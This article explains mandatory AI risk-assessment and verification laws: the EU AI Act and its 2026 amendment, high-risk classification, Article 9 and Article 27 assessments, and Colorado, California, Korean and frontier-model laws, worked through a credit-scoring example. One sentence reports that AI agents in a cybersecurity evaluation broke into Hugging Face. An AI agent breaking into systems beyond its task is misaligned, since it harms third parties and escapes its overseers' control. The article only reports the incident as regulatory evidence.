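# Mandatory safety verification and risk-assessment reporting for AI in high-risk uses

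## What verification and reporting rules ask of companies, and where they apply

Mandatory verification and risk-assessment reporting rules cover high-risk uses of AI, which are uses that a law subjects to stricter duties because errors can seriously harm people's safety or rights. Typical examples are lending, hiring, medicine and policing. A company that sells or uses AI for such a purpose must work out what harm the system could do, check the system against stated requirements, and either file the results with a regulator or keep them ready for one. The fullest example is the European Union's AI Act, which EU legislators adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. Laws in South Korea, China and several US states impose some of the same duties.

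The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, gives the reason for such rules. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a person who is denied a job or a public benefit may be unable to tell whether the treatment was unfair. Suppose a vendor sells a credit-scoring model to a bank, which uses the scores to decide 100,000 consumer loan applications a year. If the model leads the bank to wrongly refuse 1% of them, 1,000 people a year go without a loan, and few will ever learn that the model was at fault.

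### From classification to enforcement

A complete regime has six steps. The first is classification, which determines whether the law singles out a particular use. The Commission's examples of high-risk AI include credit scoring that can keep people from getting a loan, so the vendor's model is covered. A spam filter is not covered; Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) give it as an example of minimal risk in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*.

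The company then writes a risk assessment, which describes what harm the system could do, how likely and severe that harm is, and what the company has done about it. The vendor might record that its model scores recent immigrants too low because their credit histories are short, estimate how many applicants this affects, and describe the data it added to correct the problem.

Verification means checking whether the system, or the company's way of working, matches the company's description. For a lending model, that could mean running it on old loan files, where the bank already knows who repaid, and comparing the error rate for immigrants with a limit fixed in advance. The EU's formal version is the conformity assessment, which must be complete before anyone sells or uses the system.

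Depending on the law, the company then gives the regulator the whole assessment, a summary, or nothing until the regulator asks. Monitoring begins once the system is in use, because a model that was accurate for last year's applicants can become inaccurate when interest rates rise or the bank starts lending to students. The last step is enforcement, in which an authority demands documents, orders corrections, takes a system off the market or fines the company.

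Few laws contain all six steps, and Colorado's now has fewer than it did. The state's 2024 AI law would have required companies to conduct yearly impact assessments and use reasonable care. Legislators replaced it before it took effect, and the new version drops both duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026). Companies still have to document their systems, inform consumers and keep records. The new version is therefore an enforceable disclosure law rather than a risk-assessment regime like the 2024 version.

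### Why providers and deployers have different duties

The AI Act divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built its own model would be both.

The split of duties between vendor and bank follows what each knows and controls. The vendor chose the training data and can retrain the model, but it does not see who applies for loans at the bank, what score the bank treats as a pass, or whether loan officers ever overrule the result. In the EU, the vendor has the heavier duties, including the risk assessment of the system and the conformity assessment. The bank must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to a competent person and monitor the system's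 performance. Some deployers, including those that score people's credit, must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use.

Colorado divides the duties in the same way, although its law calls the provider a "developer". According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the developer must give the deployer instructions for human review and documentation of the system's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. It must also tell the deployer about material updates. The deployer must notify consumers that it uses such a system, explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse decision, and offer a human review to anyone who asks.

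This division of duties works only if each problem arises with the party legally responsible for it, which isn't always the case. For example, a bank using a fair model can still lend unfairly if it picks a bad cut-off. The preamble to the European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that harmful bias can also result from what deployers do. The amendment therefore lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias under strict safeguards, though it does not require them to look. The original Act had allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose.

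### Who checks, and what exactly they check

In first-party checking, a company checks its own system, while in third-party checking someone independent of both the company and its customers does it. A bank that tests the vendor's model before buying it would fall between the two. The vendor's credit model goes through first-party checking, which the EU calls internal control. Among the uses that the AI Act lists, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently require a check by an outside body. American legislators have also begun to write outside checkers into law, with a yearly audit in Illinois and state-designated auditors under California's SB 813.

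People also use "verification" loosely for three activities. An evaluation tests a model by feeding it inputs and measuring the outputs, which gives a number such as the share of good borrowers it scores as bad. In an audit, someone reads a company's records, interviews its staff and compares what they do with what the law or the company's own policy requires. Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard.

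ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for certifying an organisation's AI management. Irigoyen and colleagues describe the certificate as covering policy, roles, objectives and continuous improvement. A vendor could earn it honestly and still sell a credit model that misjudges immigrants, because certification doesn't require testing the model on them. Conversely, a model may pass every test at a company that has no procedure for noticing if it later goes wrong.

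### Checks before release and liability after harm

Legislators could instead rely on liability, letting companies sell what they like and making them pay when someone proves harm. This costs little until something goes wrong, and it leaves prevention to the company, which knows its system best. It works poorly when victims cannot tell they were harmed or cannot prove it, which is roughly the position of the 1,000 loan applicants.

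Liability also fails when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. This problem is relevant to a separate group of US state laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the definition of catastrophic risk that these states share almost word for word: a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with biological weapons. The strictest duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue, so a developer just above that threshold could cause damage equal to about two years of its revenue.

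Every provider has to pay for checks before release, including those whose systems would never have hurt anyone, and someone has to know beforehand what an acceptable system looks like. Most jurisdictions combine these checks with liability after harm occurs. Colorado's law creates no new right for individuals to sue, but it sets how courts divide fault between developer and deployer when someone sues for discrimination under older law.

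The EU modelled its advance checks on product safety rules. Since 1985, EU laws on goods such as toys, lifts and machines have set only the essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. The manufacturer tests the product, signs a declaration that it conforms and attaches the CE mark. A notified body, an outside organisation designated by an EU state, also checks some riskier products. The system relies on harmonised standards. Once the Commission has officially referenced one, a manufacturer that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

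The AI Act extends this approach to software, where it fits imperfectly. Engineers have long agreed on how to measure the load a lift can bear, but there is no comparable agreement on how large a gap in error rates between two groups of borrowers is too large. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without a standard the vendor has to guess what an inspector will accept.

### Why the EU moved its dates

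According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI, came out in October 2026. The rest were still in development, so vendors do not yet have a harmonised standard for how accurate or robust their models must be.

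The other cause was that national governments were slow to set up the required authorities. Each EU state needs an authority that can designate notified bodies and a market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems already on sale. The preamble to the 2026 amendment cites delays in both the authorities and the standards, and concludes that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. Providers would have had duties with no settled way to meet them and, in some countries, no authority to answer their questions.

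The amendment delayed the duties for listed uses, such as credit and hiring, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have begun. It left the dates for the bans on certain uses of AI unchanged, and most of those bans have applied since February 2025.

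The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, and the preamble only urges the Commission to have supporting measures in place "in due time". One standard has been published and a year remains, so it seems quite possible that a deadline will again approach before the standards are ready.

If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a system before 2 December 2027, it can go on selling the same model afterwards without a conformity assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other systems, the rule gives vendors an incentive to release early and then leave the design alone, which is a poor incentive for a credit model that needs regular updating.

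### Which laws bind whom, and from when

| Law | Whom it binds | Start date and status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed uses | Providers and deployers of AI for credit, hiring and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | Providers and deployers of AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself one | 2 August 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies that develop "high-impact" AI or offer products and services built on it | In force since 22 January 2026; grace period on fines of at least a year |
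| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools that materially influence decisions on loans, jobs, housing and similar matters | 1 January 2027; rules in draft in late October |
| California, privacy regulations | Businesses above a revenue or data threshold | Risk assessments since 1 January 2026, first filings due by 1 April 2028; automated-decision duties from 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, chiefly large ones | In force since 1 January 2026 |
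| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, chiefly large ones | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Providers of public services that can sway public opinion | In force since 15 August 2023 |

Whether the EU, South Korean and Colorado laws apply depends mainly on what the AI is used for, while the frontier laws apply based on the size of the model and its developer. The frontier laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" developer is one that also earns over $500 million a year. The vendor's credit model is far below the training threshold. China's Article 17, as Irigoyen and colleagues summarise it, requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from generative AI services that can shape opinion or mobilise the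 public, so a credit model that does not communicate with people falls outside that rule too.

California's privacy regulations apply more narrowly than Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that California's automated-decision duties apply only where a tool substantially replaces human judgement, and only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as handling the personal data of 100,000 consumers or households a year. Colorado's law has no size threshold, and it can cover a tool that only assists a decision if the tool affects the outcome.

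Colorado's start date is the least certain in the table. The AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to overturn the 2024 law, and the US Department of Justice moved to join the suit in support of xAI. The state attorney general then agreed to a pause. Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes the joint motion, in which the attorney general disclaims any intention to enforce the law, or any replacement, until the rulemaking is over. The court granted the motion on 27 April, and the governor signed the replacement on 14 May.

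Draft rules of 6 October keep the start date of 1 January 2027 but promise to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that this promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The objection has some merit, but until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any violation that it can fix, so a case over such a violation could not start before March 2027 even on the official timetable.

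The frontier laws are more secure. Illinois became the third state to have one when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), and lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the laws' shared template already works as a national standard. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act of 23 July 2026, would set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). All three states let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated, but Illinois will accept only a standard with outside audits at least as strict as its own.

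## How laws decide which uses of AI are high-risk

Article 6 of the AI Act determines whether the vendor's credit model is high-risk in the EU. A system can qualify because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The provider applies this test itself before release. If a market surveillance authority later disagrees with the result, it can order the provider to comply, and it can fine a provider that misclassified the system to escape the rules.

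The fullest guide to the test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which has about 150 pages on Annex III alone. The Commission published it on 19 May 2026, three and a half months after the legal deadline. It took comments until 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, but does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Regulators will probably still start from it, and lawyers already treat the draft as the best available indication of what regulators will do, as in SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

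The Act covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, such as a prediction or a decision, so the high-risk test does not apply to other software. The vendor's model qualifies because it learned from past loans which applicants tend to repay. A scorecard on which bank staff had set every value by hand (say, 50 points for owning a home) would not qualify, even if it refused the same people. The Act also bans some uses outright, and documenting them does not make them lawful. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

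### AI in regulated products

Article 6(1) covers AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The amended text, which a law firm has marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets two conditions, and a system must meet both:

- The system is a safety component of a product under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product.
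- That safety law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product.

Software that looks for tumours on scans is high-risk because it is a medical device in its own right and an outside body normally has to check it before sale.

Components are harder to classify. In 2026 legislators decided that the definition of "safety component" was too unclear and could cover too much, so they explained what a safety function is. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose.

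Three new paragraphs in Article 6 refine the test in Article 6(1). Under paragraph 1a, an AI system is not a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. This excludes a system that decides which lift car answers a call, but not an AI camera that keeps the lift doors from closing on a passenger, which clearly has a safety function. Under paragraph 1b, however, the dispatching system is a safety component if its failure would endanger passengers, for instance by moving a car while its doors are open. Under paragraph 1c, AI in a product is not high-risk under Article 6(1) if the product needs an outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

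Paragraph 1b removes much of what paragraph 1a grants. The preamble to the European Union's amendment emphasises the provider's intent, and adds that AI does not have a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product. But the manufacturer still has to work out what happens when an optimisation system fails, which is a large part of a safety analysis.

The amendment also took machinery, such as factory robots, out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. That seems fair for the classification of listed uses, since the amendment did not change their exemptions. It is less fair for machinery makers, who now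 have a different law to follow.

### The eight areas of Annex III

The credit model is not part of any regulated product, so whether it is high-risk depends on Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas.

| Area | Listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, inferring sensitive traits, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic, digital infrastructure, water, gas, heating and electricity |
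| Education | Deciding admissions, evaluating learning, choosing a level of education, detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruiting and selecting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks, monitoring performance |
| Essential services | Assessing claims for public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, prioritising emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Predicting who may become a victim or reoffend, lie detection, judging evidence, profiling in investigations |
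| Migration and borders | Lie detection, assessing the risk a traveller poses, examining visa and asylum applications, identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

A system can belong to one of these areas without being high-risk, because only the specific uses listed under each area count. In employment, the European Commission considers a tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter high-risk, but not one that helps applicants improve their own CVs. Both tools affect who gets an interview, but the employer does not control the applicant's tool.

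The provider's intended purpose decides whether a system has a listed use. That purpose includes what the provider writes in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Adding a human decision-maker does not change it. If a bank has a loan officer approve every decision, its credit model still has a listed use, and human oversight is already one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

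### Classifying the credit model

Suppose the vendor's model takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a score from 0 to 1,000. The bank refuses most applicants who score below 600, though a loan officer can overrule the score. The model is high-risk because Annex III lists AI intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. The Commission's draft includes a nearly identical system as an example.

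Fairly small changes to the product would give a different answer under the draft:

- **Companies only.** A model that assesses businesses from their accounts is not high-risk, even if an owner personally backs the loan.
- **Luxuries only.** A model for travel loans or premium credit cards is outside the list, because the Commission does not regard these as essential services. The vendor has to show that this is the only intended use.
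- **Fraud detection.** A tool whose main purpose is to spot forged payslips or identity documents falls under an exception in the Act, even if the bank also uses its output when assessing credit.
- **Pricing only.** A system that sets interest rates from a score produced elsewhere is not covered. One that both scores applicants and sets their rates is.
- **Existing borrowers.** A system that only watches current loans for signs of default is not covered either.

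The line between pricing a loan and approving it is the hardest of these to defend. A bank that offers someone a loan at a rate they can't afford has effectively refused them, yet the system that set the rate may fall outside the high-risk rules. Fraud detection has a similar problem, since an applicant can lose the loan if the software wrongly flags a genuine payslip as forged, just as they can with a low credit score.

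### The exemptions, and why profiling cancels them

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that has a listed use but does not pose a significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The system has to meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews or checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register.
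- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. An audit of anonymised hiring records for bias would qualify.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating an application for benefits.

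The Commission reads the conditions for exemption narrowly and treats the list as complete, so a provider whose system meets none of them can't argue that it is harmless anyway. A system that meets one may be exempt even if some risk remains. Its provider must still write down its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database.

The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, economic situation, health or reliability. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting how they will behave is. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for odd patterns in a company's hiring. The tool could normally be exempt, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

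The credit model profiles people because it evaluates each applicant's economic situation and predicts whether they will repay, so the vendor cannot claim an exemption. The same is true of most listed uses that score or rank individuals. In practice, the exemptions cover supporting tools that handle documents, calendars and records.

### A borderline case: the payslip reader

Suppose the vendor also sells a tool that reads payslips and enters each applicant's income on a form. The Act's preamble lists converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. If a bank bought the tool just to keep its files in order, the tool would be exempt.

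If the vendor sells the income-reading tool together with the credit model, the exemption probably no longer applies. The Commission treats several AI systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so that providers can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. Here, income feeds directly into the credit score, so if the tool misreads €2,300 a month as €230, the applicant will very likely score below 600.

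Yet the Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, even though a bad summary could do similar damage. The difference seems to be that the official has to review the relevant information in the reports, while nobody at the bank looks at the payslip again. Human involvement can therefore help show that a task is merely procedural or preparatory, but a provider can't exempt a system simply by requiring a person to approve the output.

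The vendor could also lose the exemption by adding a small feature. If the tool labelled an applicant's income "stable" or "irregular", it would be evaluating that person's economic situation, which is profiling.

### A general-purpose agent that a user turns to hiring

An employer subscribes to an AI agent to handle email and calendars. The agent is general-purpose, meaning it can carry out many kinds of computer task on request. A manager then asks it to read 300 CVs and pick ten people to interview. Selecting candidates is a listed high-risk use, so whether the agent is classified as high-risk depends on whether its provider intended it to be used this way.

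The European Commission considers high-risk uses part of an agent's intended purpose if the provider presents the agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Ruling out hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. Lawyers at DLA Piper (2026) think this standard may be hard to meet, since many providers of general-purpose AI market it for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

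The provider also could not show that the agent isn't high-risk by describing each step separately. Opening a file, copying out a candidate's qualifications and sending an invitation may each be procedural, but the Commission considers linked actions as a whole, and these actions combined select people for jobs.

If the provider has clearly excluded hiring everywhere, the agent was not high-risk when it went on sale. An employer that uses it for hiring may have changed its intended purpose and, if so, takes on a provider's duties. One request from one manager does not obviously amount to such a change, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the question.

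A court might reject the strict view. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its materials, while the draft counts every foreseeable high-risk use as intended if the materials don't address it. But rejecting the strict view would let providers escape the rules by being vague about what their products are for. If it stands, providers of general-purpose agents will have to either meet the high-risk requirements or consistently exclude the listed uses, and excluding them is much cheaper.

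### How the list can change

The Commission can add a use to Annex III without new legislation if the use belongs to one of the eight areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed do. It has to consider, among other things, how many people the system could harm, whether they can opt out, how much weaker their position is than the deployer's, and how reversible the outcome is. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk if doing so does not lower overall protection. The Act also calls for a yearly review of the list.

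The Commission could therefore close the gap on loan pricing, because access to essential services is already one of the eight areas in Annex III. Adding a ninth area would require the Parliament and the member states to amend the Act. AI companions for teenagers, for example, do not obviously fit any existing area, so covering them might require an amendment even if they caused serious harm.

The Commission can also change the conditions for exemption. It may add a condition if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems do not pose a significant risk, and it must delete one if such evidence shows that the deletion is needed to maintain protection.

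### How often companies can't tell

In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, applied the Act's classification rules to 106 AI systems for use in company functions such as marketing, production and human resources. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not determine the class of the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Commission had assumed 5% to 15% when it proposed the Act.

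These figures do not show what share of the AI on the market is high-risk, because the institute chose the systems instead of sampling at random. It also worked from a draft of the law, before legislators had settled the exemptions. The 40% still matters because the people classifying the systems had studied the rules closely, unlike a typical software company. The Commission's examples should settle many of these cases, but will settle fewer where the answer depends on how a customer combines several tools, as with the payslip reader.

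### Colorado, California and South Korea

Colorado's law covers "consequential decisions", while California's privacy regulations cover "significant decisions", meaning those that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The two tests differ from each other and from the EU's mainly in how much the AI has to contribute to a decision.

Suppose a loan officer at the bank reads every file, understands what the model's score means and regularly overrules it. In the EU, the model is still high-risk. Colorado's law covers the model if the score still affects outcomes. California's automated-decision duties don't apply, because the model does not replace or substantially replace human judgement. They would apply if the officer approved whatever the model suggested, since a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer can interpret the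 output, consider other relevant information and change the decision.

California's rules also probably exclude much of a bank's loan data, because the state's privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. A landlord who uses a model to screen tenants might therefore have more duties than a bank that uses the same model to grant loans.

South Korea's AI Basic Act classifies a system as "high-impact AI" if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and belongs to a listed field. The fields include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, and the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations. They also include decisions that greatly affect a person's rights and duties, for which the statute gives hiring and loan screening as examples. The credit model is clearly in a listed field, so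 whether it is high-impact depends on how serious its effects are.

A Korean company must review in advance whether its AI is high-impact. It can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm its conclusion, and the ministry can consult an expert committee before replying. The EU has no equivalent formal ruling. A provider in doubt can ask the Commission's service desk or a national authority, but it remains responsible for the classification. A procedure like Korea's would help with the 40% of systems that appliedAI could not classify, provided that answers came quickly and companies described their systems accurately.

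### Should laws look at uses or at capabilities?

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois use thresholds of computing power and revenue instead of a list of uses. These thresholds are much easier to apply than Annex III because a developer can check them against its training records and accounts.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argued against this approach when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that exceeded the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom objected that it ignored "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments". He argued that it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, while smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

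The credit model supports him, since a law based on computing power would never reach it, however many applicants it wrongly refused.

Some dangers arise outside the areas a law lists. Asking a chatbot for help making a pathogen, for example, does not fall under credit, hiring or policing. A model can also do damage before it is deployed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an investigation by the evaluator METR. Annex III of the AI Act does not cover the testing of general-purpose models, and the Act as a whole excludes testing before a system goes on the market, unless it happens in real-world conditions.

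Computing power is only a rough measure of what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing power, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models unless legislators keep lowering it. A revenue threshold can miss a dangerous model built by a small company, but it spares small companies duties they could hardly afford.

Each approach misses what the other is designed to catch, so the case for having both seems strong, and several legislatures have reached the same conclusion. According to European Parliament Research, the EU regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations needs the stricter treatment. South Korea has a computing threshold alongside its list of high-impact fields. A year after his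 veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the vendor rebuilt its credit model on top of a large general-purpose model, both kinds of rule could apply in the EU. The general-purpose model's developer would have duties because of what the model can do, and the vendor because it sells credit scores.

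## What a risk assessment has to contain

The vendor of a high-risk credit model has to assess the risks it poses wherever customers use it, while a bank that uses the model has to assess the effects on its own applicants. Articles 9 and 27 of the AI Act set out what each assessment must contain.

### The vendor's duty under Article 9

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to manage risk throughout a system's life. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Only harm to health, safety or fundamental rights counts, so the provider of a loan-scoring system must consider applicants who are wrongly refused a loan, but not the bank's losses when borrowers default.

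The process has four steps:

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. For the credit model, one risk is that recent immigrants get low scores because their credit histories are short.
2. It estimates and evaluates those risks, along with the risks of foreseeable misuse. Misuse means use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, such as an employer using credit scores to screen job applicants.
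3. It adopts measures to address the risks.
4. It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

Once the system is in use, the provider must also evaluate any risks that show up in monitoring data, and update the assessment.

The provider must first eliminate or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If adding rent payments to the data would correct the scores of recent immigrants, the vendor can't simply warn the bank that those scores are too low.

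Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A bank's policy of lending less in poor districts is therefore outside the provider's assessment. It is less clear whether the provider must reduce risks from misuse, because the step on adopting measures refers only to risks from intended use, while a later paragraph requires the provider to reduce all the risks it has evaluated. A provider that recorded a likely misuse and did nothing about it would risk breaching the article.

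The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. It must test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance.

### From the assessment to the technical file

The risk assessment becomes part of the technical documentation, a file that the provider must complete before release and keep up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in its marked-up text of the Act. Apart from a detailed description of the risk management process, the file has to include:

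- the system's purpose, its design, what it optimises for and any trade-offs the provider made
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected and cleaned it
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- expected accuracy, overall and for particular groups of people
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of discrimination
- why the chosen performance measures suit the system
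- the plan for monitoring the system after release

The items on accuracy and unintended outcomes would be hard to fill in without a real risk assessment, because a vendor that has never considered recent immigrants has no reason to measure the model's accuracy for them. The item on performance measures is also useful because it would require the vendor to explain why overall accuracy is a suitable measure. A credit model can be 95% accurate overall and still be much less accurate for a group that makes up 8% of applicants.

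Small and medium-sized companies could already use a shorter version of this file, and the European Union's 2026 amendment extends that option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of medium-sized. The Commission has to produce a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The form still has to cover every element of Annex IV, so the work it saves depends on how much detail the Commission asks for.

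Deciding what evidence supports each entry is harder. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's duties into 11 broad requirements and matches each with activities that someone can check. It distinguishes controls, such as procedures and records, from tests of how a system behaves. All seven activities it lists for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that a person can take over from the system. A bank could pass all seven without knowing how often its loan officers catch a wrong score, even though the remaining risk depends on that rate.

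### The bank's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to carry out the assessment for any use listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. Other private companies must do so only if they use AI to score people's credit or to price life or health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants is therefore normally exempt, even though the law classes its system as high-risk, just like a bank's credit-scoring system.

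The assessment has six elements:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the provider's information
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and a way to complain

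The bank must complete the assessment before first use, update it when any element changes, and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. In similar cases, it can rely on its own earlier assessment or on one made by the provider.

Unlike Article 9, Article 27 does not require a bank to reduce the risks it finds or to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The bank could complete the assessment by accurately reporting that its lending process will wrongly refuse loans to hundreds of immigrants and describing its complaints procedure. Article 27 would not make this lending unlawful, though equality law might.

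Many deployers must also write a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It describes how the organisation will process personal data, whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, what risks it creates for people and how the organisation will limit them. A bank that scores applicants automatically will generally need one, and much of the document overlaps with the Article 27 assessment.

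The original AI Act said that the fundamental rights assessment should "complement" the data protection assessment, which left it unclear how much a deployer had to write twice. Since the 2026 amendment, a deployer can refer to the data protection assessment, or copy the relevant parts, wherever it already meets a duty under Article 27. If a bank's data protection assessment deals mainly with hackers stealing payslips, it does not meet the duty to describe the risks of unfairly refusing applicants, so the bank would still have to write that part.

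The AI Office must also develop a template questionnaire for deployers, possibly with an automated tool. This duty was in the original Act, and the amendment adds that the template must allow for cross-references where relevant. The choice of questions matters a good deal, because the bank could answer "Could the system discriminate?" in one word but would have to get figures to say how many applicants in each group it expects to refuse wrongly.

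### A draft for the credit model

Suppose that 8,000 of the bank's 100,000 yearly applicants are recent immigrants. The model wrongly leads to refusals for 4% of them, or 320 people, and for 680 of the other 92,000 applicants, which is about 0.7%. Together they are the 1,000 people a year from the original example. The core of the two assessments might then look like this:

| | Vendor, under Article 9 | Bank, under Article 27 |
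|---|---|---|
| Use | Scores consumers from 0 to 1,000 for personal loans | Refuses most applicants who score below 600; 100,000 applications a year |
| People at risk | People with short credit histories, especially recent immigrants | About 8,000 recent immigrants a year |
| Harm | With a cut-off of 600, wrong refusals for 4% of recent immigrants and 0.7% of others | 320 recent immigrants a year wrongly lose a loan, and some borrow elsewhere at much higher rates |
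| Foreseeable misuse | Customers use the score to screen tenants or job applicants | Not a required element |
| Measures | Adds rent and utility payments to the data, which cuts the 4% to 2%; gives error rates in the instructions | A loan officer who can overrule the score reads every file with less than two years of credit history |
| If harm occurs | Corrects the model and informs customers | Answers complaints within 14 days and reopens wrongly refused applications; a named manager can suspend the model |
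| Remaining risk | 2% of recent immigrants, which the vendor must judge acceptable or reduce further | 160 people a year, minus those whom the loan officers catch |

Neither the vendor nor the bank could have filled in the other's column, and a change by one can make the other's figures useless. If the bank raised its cut-off to 650, the vendor's error rates would no longer apply there.

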